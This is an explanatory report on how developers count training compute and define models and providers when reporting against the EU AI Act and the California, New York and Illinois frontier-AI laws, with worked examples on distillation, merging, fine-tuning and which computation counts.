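# Reporting AI training compute and capability levels against regulatory thresholds

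## What the thresholds are and who must report against them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the law places duties on an AI model's developer or presumes something about the model. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois all set such thresholds. All four rely heavily on self-assessment, in which the developer calculates how much computation its training used, compares the result with the threshold, and reports if required. The laws also cover capability, meaning what a model can do, and the developer usually makes the first assessment of that too.

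### Operations, speeds and stages of training

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A total in FLOP measures work done, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Writers often blur the distinction. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) uses both "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" for the same total, although engineers often use "FLOPS" for speed.

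A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s completes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so 10,000 such chips complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A single model trained with all of that compute would be well past the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a third of the way to the 10^26 FLOP threshold that the American states use.

Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first large run on broad data, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever scored well. Developers also train on synthetic data, which another AI model has produced and which takes computation to produce. The rules differ on which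 of these operations count toward the legal total.

### Why the law uses compute

Legislators care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy for it. With similar methods and data, a model trained with more compute is usually more capable. Better methods make compute a less reliable proxy because they produce more capability from the same number of operations.

Compute is attractive as a threshold partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. They have to reserve chips and budget for a large training run in advance, whereas a model cannot be tested until it exists. Two of the laws make use of these advance estimates. The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the AI Act, says that a provider must notify it once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or once it becomes known that the model will. Under the New York State Senate's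 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that has begun training a frontier model is already a frontier developer if it intends to use enough computing power.

Training cost also rises with compute. A supporting statement included in a California Legislature analysis of the state's bill, SB 53, links the 10^26 threshold to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A threshold that high leaves out start-ups and university laboratories without a list of exemptions. The EU's lowest figure, 10^23 FLOP, is a thousand times lower. The Commission describes it as typical for training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset.

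The laws recognize that the proxy is imperfect. In the EU, the 10^25 figure creates only a presumption. A provider may argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission may place a model below the figure in the stricter class. The 10^23 figure has exceptions both above and below it. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. New York's definition is more rigid than the EU's. A foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) is a frontier model once its training exceeds 10^26 operations, and the statute has no procedure for showing that the model is weak.

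New York has also stopped using compute spending to define "large developers". Its earlier bill set the threshold at 100 million dollars spent on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this with a revenue test identical to California's. Revenue is easier to establish because companies already keep accounts of it. In all three states, a developer now qualifies as a frontier developer based on compute, and a frontier developer counts as "large", with additional duties, if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

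### The four laws

The EU and California rules already apply in December 2026. California's duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and published frameworks and audits from 2028.

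| Law | Threshold | Who reports what to whom | Is a compute figure itself reported? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | The provider that places the model on the EU market gives technical documentation to the AI Office on request, gives information to companies building on the model, and publishes a summary of the training content | Yes, on request: the documentation covers computational resources | European Commission |
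| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative (presumption) | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks at the latest and reports serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes: the notification rests on the figure, and the documentation covers computational resources | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report and reports critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; large ones also publish a framework | No: it decides who is covered | National Law Review |
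| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report and reports incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours; large ones also publish a framework and file a disclosure statement with the office | Not in the listed contents, though the office may require more | New York State Senate |
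| Illinois SB 315 (disclosure statements from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report and reports incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours; large ones also file a disclosure statement and, from 2028, publish a framework and commission an annual audit | Not in the listed contents, though the agency may require more | Illinois General Assembly |

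The three state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so they include training in whole-number arithmetic. At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Only the EU rules put information about compute into a document that a regulator can routinely demand. Because of the EU's lower threshold, a provider whose model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP must document its computational resources and show the AI Office the documentation on request, even though it does not have to send a notification of systemic risk. (Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk.) The American states have no lower tier. A developer that estimates its largest model at 9 × 10^25 operations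 has no duties to them under these laws, and if it has miscounted, officials have no filing in which they could notice the mistake.

A state may never learn how many operations a developer used to train a model, even one above the threshold. A New York transparency report includes details such as the model's release date, supported languages and modalities, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can complete the report without stating the number of operations, although it must have calculated that number to know that the duty applied.

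The disclosure statements could change that. New York and Illinois both require a statement to include the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, plus any other information the responsible agency requires, which could include a compute figure. Without a current statement, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. The codified New York section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), provides for a penalty of 1,000 dollars for each day on which a developer fails to file or fails to correct false information. Each agency must also publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will give outsiders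 a crude form of compute reporting, since a company on it has accepted that it passed 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in revenue.

The other duties carry larger penalties. In New York and Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation, such as not publishing a required document or not following its own framework, and up to $3 million for a later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

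### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override them over the past year, which came from the executive branch. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has that power. At the end of November it was unclear whether either effort would produce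 a court ruling.

Congress may pass a statute, although an earlier attempt failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Republican and a Democratic member introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would cover developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from adding substantive obligations in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it to override only the less stringent state laws, according to press reports summarized in *November 2026 US Tech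 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under that version, developers would still have to read the state statutes.

State compute thresholds differ little, although industry's main complaint is inconsistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of a technology trade association warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. New York and Illinois define the quantity of computing power in almost the same words. California uses the same figure and, like them, adds later fine-tuning to the original run. Only developers that also sell in Europe need a second calculation.

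### The status of the EU guidelines

That European calculation relies on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), in which the Commission explains how it interprets the Act. The guidelines appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply, but Mayer Brown's note of 30 July 2026 dates them 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another.

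This is probably a mistake. The two dates contradict each other, the first is off by exactly one year, and the content Mayer Brown describes, including the indicative 10^23 threshold, matches the 2025 text. The Commission's own page for the guidelines gives only the 2025 date. A later revision is still possible, so a provider preparing a notification should download the current text and record its date.

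The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. A provider may count its compute differently, but should expect to have to defend its method. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

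### Safety frameworks, and the problem of categories

Compute brings a developer under these laws, but much of what it then reports concerns capability. The capability levels usually come from the developer's safety framework, a document in which it states which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches each level. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has levels named CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. The state laws require large frontier developers to have such a document, which they call a "frontier AI framework". New York and Illinois require it to cover the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but let the developer set them. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident of certain kinds that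 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A company's own levels, such as High or CB-1, need not match this definition.

Compute has a similar difficulty, because the developer records it in different categories from those the regulator asks for. For example, if a company's log shows 40 million GPU-hours on one cluster over a quarter (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), then at a sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the cluster completed about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But the AI Act's threshold applies to each model separately, and the company used the cluster to pre-train a new model, post-train two older ones, generate synthetic data and run unsuccessful experiments. The log doesn't show how many of the hours went to the new model. If it took a sixth of them, its total is about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for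 systemic risk. If it took a fifth, its total is about 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission.

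## Which model and which developer a figure belongs to

A developer must decide what counts as one model before it can calculate a compute total. A broad definition combines several rounds of training into one total, while a narrow one divides them among several models with smaller totals. The developer must also work out whether it or another company has to report, since one company may have trained the original model and another may have modified it.

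### The EU's definition: one large pre-training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, even if smaller experimental runs came first. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as development of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

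For now, the European Commission treats every version descended from the same large pre-training run by the same provider as one model. Providers often make small changes to models already on the market, and sometimes train one much further and sell it under a new name. The Commission says in an online FAQ that it is hard, at present, to decide which changes should create a new model. A release advertised as new may therefore legally be an existing model, and outsiders may need unpublished details of its training to tell.

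Developers use other units in their own records:

| Developer's unit | What it means | Treatment under the EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | The name customers see, which can stay the same when the model behind it changes | Two names for versions from one pre-training run refer to one model |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training | A stage of the model, with no separate legal total |
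| Size variant | A smaller or larger version, usually with a different price and speed | A separate model if it had its own large pre-training run; unclear if the developer distilled it from a larger model |
| Model family | A group of variants sold under a shared name | May contain several models, each with its own total |

For example, if a developer separately pre-trains small, medium and large variants with 4 × 10^24, 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, only the large one exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Adding the compute for the small and medium variants would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly suggest that they required notification.

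California's reporting rules also apply to individual versions of a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large frontier developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. An update could therefore require a new report in California but only revised documentation in the EU.

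### Updates, merged models and routers

Yearly updates can push a model over the EU threshold even if each update is small. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.2 × 10^24 to update it each year. The total is 9.4 × 10^24 after two updates and 1.06 × 10^25 after three, so the third update makes the model subject to notification. The European Commission tells providers to monitor compute throughout the model's entire lifecycle, which includes its time on the market, though a provider might object that recital 111 of the AI Act refers to work that improves a model "prior to deployment".

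The definition also affects when the rules start to apply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) pointed out that the Act left unclear whether modifying an older model would end its transitional period. The European Commission applies that period to the model's whole lifecycle in its guidelines, and accepts in its FAQ that a current release may still benefit. A version released in December 2026 could have until 2 August 2027 to comply if the same provider had placed an earlier version from the same pre-training run on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

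Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging. Merging takes little compute, but the European Commission counts the compute used to train the original models toward the merged model's total. If two models were trained separately with 6 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is therefore at least 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

If two merged versions of a model share a common base, adding their totals counts the base twice, although the developer trained it only once. For example, if the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each version took another 5 × 10^23, the two totals add up to 1.3 × 10^25. Counting each operation once gives 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission does not discuss common bases in its passage on merging, so the provider should explain this adjustment in its records.

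Some products use a router, which might send easy questions to a small model and harder ones to a large model. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds components such as a user interface. On that basis, the routed product is a system, and each model behind it has its own compute total. The provider cannot omit a model just because customers never choose it by name, since putting its own model into a product it sells in the EU also places that model on the market. However, models from the same pre-training run share one total.

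The distinction is less clear in California, because SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs. Someone could argue that a routed product is itself a model, so two components trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would together exceed 10^26. This argument seems weak if the developer trained the components separately, because a frontier model must itself have been "trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

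### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model, usually smaller and cheaper to run, to imitate a more capable "parent". The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, so it treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Yet under its annex on compute, a provider need not count the compute used to train the parent, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

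These passages can lead to different classifications. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating its outputs for the student and training the student took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the student is a later version of the parent, it belongs to a model that has already passed 10^25 FLOP. If the student is a separate model and the parent's training does not count, its total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which does not trigger a notification.

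If the parent is already on the EU market, the provider should have notified the Commission about it, and the only open question is whether the systemic-risk duties extend to the student. That question matters more if the provider uses the parent only for internal research and sells the student, because the student's classification may then depend entirely on how the provider reads the guidelines, and outsiders may not know that the parent exists.

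One way to reconcile the passages is to look at where the student's parameters came from. If a developer creates the student by deleting some of the parent's parameters and training the rest, the student starts from the parent's parameters, and the Commission counts the compute behind parameters used to initialize a model. If the student instead starts from random values and has its own large pre-training run, the provider can more easily treat it as a separate model and leave out the parent.

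This interpretation leaves some cases unclear. If a student model starts from random parameter values and learns only from its parent's outputs, it is debatable whether it has had a large pre-training run of its own. The phrase about a parent that "coincides" with the model is also difficult. Read literally, it could let a provider leave out a model's earlier training after training the model further on its own outputs, although the same annex requires providers to count all compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

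The law firm Orrick reads the lifecycle rule strictly in *EU Commission* (2025), saying that later development by the original provider is "never a new model". This reading supports treating the student as part of its parent. The European Commission's FAQ includes both positions, stating that versions descended from one pre-training run are the same model, but also that providers need not count the training of a parent that generates synthetic data. A provider with an internal parent above 10^25 FLOP should calculate the student's total both ways and ask the AI Office which applies.

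### Who the provider is

The AI Act assigns these duties to the provider, which is the person or organization that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission gives several examples. Company A is the provider if it hires company B to develop a model and then markets it, or if it uploads its own model to a repository that another company hosts. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

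A company can also become the provider of a model that it did not develop. If a developer outside the EU clearly prohibits the use and distribution of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

It can also be unclear who has modified a model. A customer may supply data and pay for fine-tuning while the original developer runs the training on its own servers and keeps the parameters. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the parameters may be an important factor.

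### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company making the change becomes a provider. The European Commission says the company becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider.

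The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. The number of parameters usually stays the same during fine-tuning, so it cancels out:

modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ modification data ÷ original data

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), one-third of the original training compute corresponds to about 5 trillion additional tokens. This approximation is less useful for reinforcement learning, where generating the model's attempts at each task also uses compute.

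If a developer modifying a model cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is one-third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary rule. For a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the ordinary one-third threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the fallback threshold. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the figure or to make its own estimate. Its contract with the developer could also require the developer to supply the figure. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends dividing responsibilities in that contract.

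The guidelines do not specify how to treat repeated modifications. A company that fine-tunes a model four times, using 10 percent of the original compute each time, exceeds the one-third threshold in total but not in any single round. Adding the rounds together seems closer to the rule's purpose, since they may change the model as much as one large modification would.

A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and publish a summary of the data it added. If the base model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the additional safety duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional, and according to the guidelines, few modifications may currently be large enough to make the modifier a provider.

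During the transitional period, someone who modifies a model can have duties before the original developer does. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warned in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* that people could sue over a non-compliant modified model from August 2025 while the original model remained protected, which it called "farcical".

### One modification under two laws

Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune another developer's model, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The fine-tuning uses 0.5 percent of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold in the EU's indicative test, and is also below the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company therefore does not become the model's provider under that test, though it may have other duties if it builds the model into an AI system.

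In California, which model and developer a compute figure belongs to depends on how one reads two definitions in the copy of SB 53 published by AGORA. A frontier developer is a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the technical specification for a frontier model requires. That specification is more than 10^26 operations, including "the original training run" and subsequent fine-tuning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

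Under a total-compute reading of the law, the modifier is a frontier developer because it trained the fine-tuned model, which has a total of 2.01 × 10^26 operations. The law requires the developer to include the original run in that total but does not require the same company to have carried it out.

The own-compute reading takes "the person has used" to mean the company's own computation. Under it, the company that modified the model is not a frontier developer, because it used only 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of the threshold. The provision on later modifications would still serve a purpose, because it would stop a developer from avoiding the law by dividing its own training into stages below 10^26. A supporter of the total-compute reading could reply that the law's description of the compute a person must use includes the original run.

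The results for a base model of 2 × 10^26 operations are as follows:

| Compute used by the modifier | Provider under the EU's one-third test? | California, total-compute reading | California, own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | No | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

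The own-compute reading seems stronger. On the total-compute reading, someone who downloaded this model and fine-tuned it on one chip for a day could become a frontier developer, which would fit poorly with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The summary in Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) does not settle the issue, because it includes both original training and later modifications in the total without specifying who must have done the work.

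An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The modification in this example would have been well below that. SB 53 has no separate fine-tuning threshold, which is weak evidence for either reading because legislators may have wanted to count every modification, or they may have thought the general threshold of 10^26 was enough.

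A small company could avoid much of the uncertainty by publishing a transparency report anyway, since the basic contents are short. A bank or software company with annual revenue above $500 million has more at stake, because under the total-compute reading it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider how easily companies can tell whether the law covers them. The same question may arise in New York and Illinois, so companies that modify models should check the definitions there too.

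### Measuring whether a modified model is new

The compute used to modify a model is only an indirect measure of how much the model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered how to measure the change in behavior directly. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They found no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, and treated the choice of threshold as a policy decision.

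Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators give the original and modified models a score in each of four cognitive domains, then add the absolute differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C is the original score and C′ the modified score. If the scores change from (4, 3, 5, 2) to (5, 3, 6, 2), the distance is 2. The distance could instead be the largest single difference, which here is 1, but that would ignore smaller changes in the other domains.

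Adding the differences is useful for a model that changes gradually. Suppose regulators set the threshold at 5 and each yearly update raises the scores by a total of 2. No update would count as a new model if compared only with the previous version, but the third would if compared with the original, because the distance would be 6.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a method that compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The measure, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), corrects for the agreement that would be expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

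κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, suppose both models assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for correct answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for incorrect ones, or about 0.65. If observed agreement is 0.95, κ is about 0.86.

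The two methods can give different results. A modified model may answer many questions differently but keep the same overall capability scores. It may also answer easier questions identically but do much better on difficult ones, which could change its capability scores considerably but affect its average agreement with the original less. The researchers favor capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and because evaluators could use the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

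That preference has a drawback for assessing risk. Fine-tuning could make a model much better at a few dangerous tasks without changing its broad profile very much. It could also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests while leaving its capabilities unchanged. The researchers suggest adding measures of a model's behavioral tendencies, but leave this for future work.

Full testing takes time, so they also consider quicker indicators, such as the amount of compute or data used in a modification. These indicators are relevant only to changes that can alter the model's own behavior, such as fine-tuning, removing information or reducing the precision of parameters. The indicators do not apply to storing the model in a different file format, which cannot alter its behavior, or to better prompts and added tools, which change only the surrounding system.

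The Commission's one-third rule is one such indicator. The researchers call for experiments to establish how closely these indicators match changes in behavior, and doubt that developers will soon be able to predict the effects of fine-tuning reliably. Their study therefore provides a way to test the rule, but no evidence that one-third is the right fraction.

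## Which computation counts towards the total

Once a developer knows which model it is reporting on, it must decide which operations count towards that model's total. Besides adjusting the model's parameters, developers use computation to generate training data, let the model practice tasks, grade its attempts, test it and try out ideas that never reach the finished model. All the rules count the computation used to adjust the parameters, but they differ on much of the rest. Near a threshold, this difference can determine whether the developer has to report.

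### The two EU definitions

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings in its guidelines. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative total, which also covers work such as generating synthetic data. A provider must also use the cumulative total to check whether a model has systemic risk.

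Which computation a provider adds up depends on the class being tested. Suppose a provider used 9 × 10^22 FLOP to update a small language model's parameters and another 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private training data for it. The cumulative total is 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But only parameter updates count towards the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, so the model falls below that threshold, at 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

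A model's official figure can also jump when the model changes class. For example, an ordinary model might have used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates and have a cumulative total of 9.9 × 10^24. Because it is an ordinary model, its official figure is 8.4 × 10^24. If the provider then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the cumulative total passes 10^25 and the official figure becomes 1.01 × 10^25. Someone comparing the two official figures might think the provider had done a large new training run.

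The definition of training compute matters to companies that modify other developers' models, because the threshold in the one-third rule is a fraction of the original model's training compute. One-third of 8.4 × 10^24 is 2.8 × 10^24, while one-third of 1.01 × 10^25 is about 3.4 × 10^24. A company that asks the original developer for the figure should also ask which definition the developer used.

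### What the Commission includes

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should include in the cumulative total all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It bases this rule on recital 111 of the AI Act, which names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission considers a complete list impractical because training methods change too quickly, so it gives the general rule and some specific cases.

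The guidelines count any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This includes the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data, and the backward pass, in which the software works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Both count in pre-training and in all later training. Training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore counts too, even if a provider argues that it doesn't enhance capabilities. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also advise against exempting safety training. They argue that it is often hard to separate from capability training and can itself make a model more capable.

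If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it must count the forward passes that generated the data, including any data it later discarded. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the provider needed all of them to find those 10.

The guidelines make no exception for private data that another company generated, so the compute used to generate a purchased dataset still counts toward the total. They also make no exception for reuse, so if a provider trains three models on the same private dataset, the compute used to generate it appears to count in full toward each model's total.

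The rule for merged models also applies when a provider builds any other existing parameters into a model, such as those of an image-processing component it trained separately.

Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token. Under the Commission's rule, the total is at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, here 10^25 FLOP, because combining existing models may add little new capability. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit their approach by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence that this was becoming common.

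### What the Commission excludes

The European Commission lists six kinds of compute that providers need not count, and says that the list may change:

| Excluded compute | Explanation | Limit of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Generating public synthetic data | The data may be indistinguishable from other public data | Training on the data still counts |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | They diagnose the model without improving it | Applies only to "purely diagnostic" work |
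| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | They help only through what people learn from them | Discarded samples from a successful data run still count |
| Training a parent model for distillation | The compute trained a different model or an earlier stage | Generating private data with the parent still counts |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | These models guide training but are not part of the finished model | The guidelines do not mention the compute used to run them |
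| Recomputing activations (a model's intermediate results) | Developers repeat these calculations only to save memory | The original calculation still counts |

Several of these exclusions have unclear limits. The exclusion for public synthetic data does not require the data to come from someone else, so a provider could apparently reduce its total by publishing its own synthetic dataset, though this would also give the data to competitors. The guidelines do not specify when the data must become public. A provider that published a dataset only after its model had passed the threshold would have a weak case for excluding the compute used to generate it.

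The difference between a failed experiment and a discarded sample can also be small. A provider that uses 10^24 FLOP to generate data counts none of that compute if it decides the method has failed and discards all the data, but must count all of it if it keeps the best 1 percent for training. The provider should therefore record why it discarded data as well as how much.

Red-teaming is no longer purely diagnostic if developers save a model's harmful answers and use them in later safety training. The answers are then private synthetic data, and the compute that generated them probably counts towards the total.

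The exclusion for research applies when compute improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It clearly covers compute used by a researcher who tries several training methods and uses the best one in the final run. It is less clear whether it covers compute used by an automated system that runs the experiments and chooses the settings without a person. A provider that relies heavily on such a system should ask the AI Office before excluding the compute used in those experiments.

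Auxiliary models raise a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and the scores determine how the main model's parameters change. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model but does not say whether the compute used to run it counts. The Commission's general rule suggests that it does, because the scores contribute to the main model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run frozen models but not the compute used to train them.

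The exclusion of parent models has caused some confusion. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge says that a distilled model's total includes the compute used to create the original. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's list unless the distilled model and the original are legally the same model.

### Three other ways of counting

Erben and colleagues recommend three rules for calculating cumulative compute. The Commission adopted a different approach from theirs to synthetic data.

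1. A developer counts computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.
2. The developer estimates the total both from its hardware use and from the model's size and data, then takes the geometric mean of the two results. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives a slightly lower figure.)
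3. Components that together make up less than 20 percent of the total need no detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for it.

The first rule uses the same phrase, "directly contributing to parameter updates", that the Commission uses for ordinary models. In the study, the phrase also covers some computation that takes place before an update, such as a model generating its own practice attempts. The Commission does not say whether its phrase has this wider meaning, so a provider applying the 10^23 threshold could reasonably reach two different totals for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

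The 20 percent allowance is meant to reduce paperwork. The researchers chose it because their two estimation methods still differ from the combined figure by almost that much, and because thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. The allowance makes little difference for a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it matters much more near a threshold. A developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total could leave out 19 percent, report 8.9 × 10^24, and appear to be below the 10^25 threshold.

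The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, allows much smaller omissions. It accepts approximations, such as ignoring minor operations inside the model, only if together they change the total by less than 5 percent. Like the Commission, the Forum excludes recomputed activations. It also excludes discarded versions and branches of a model.

The Forum counts separately trained models as one if the developer combines them and then trains the result further. It counts a chat model and a safety filter separately if they only work side by side. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data or specify whether to count the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, so two developers could follow it carefully and still disagree about both.

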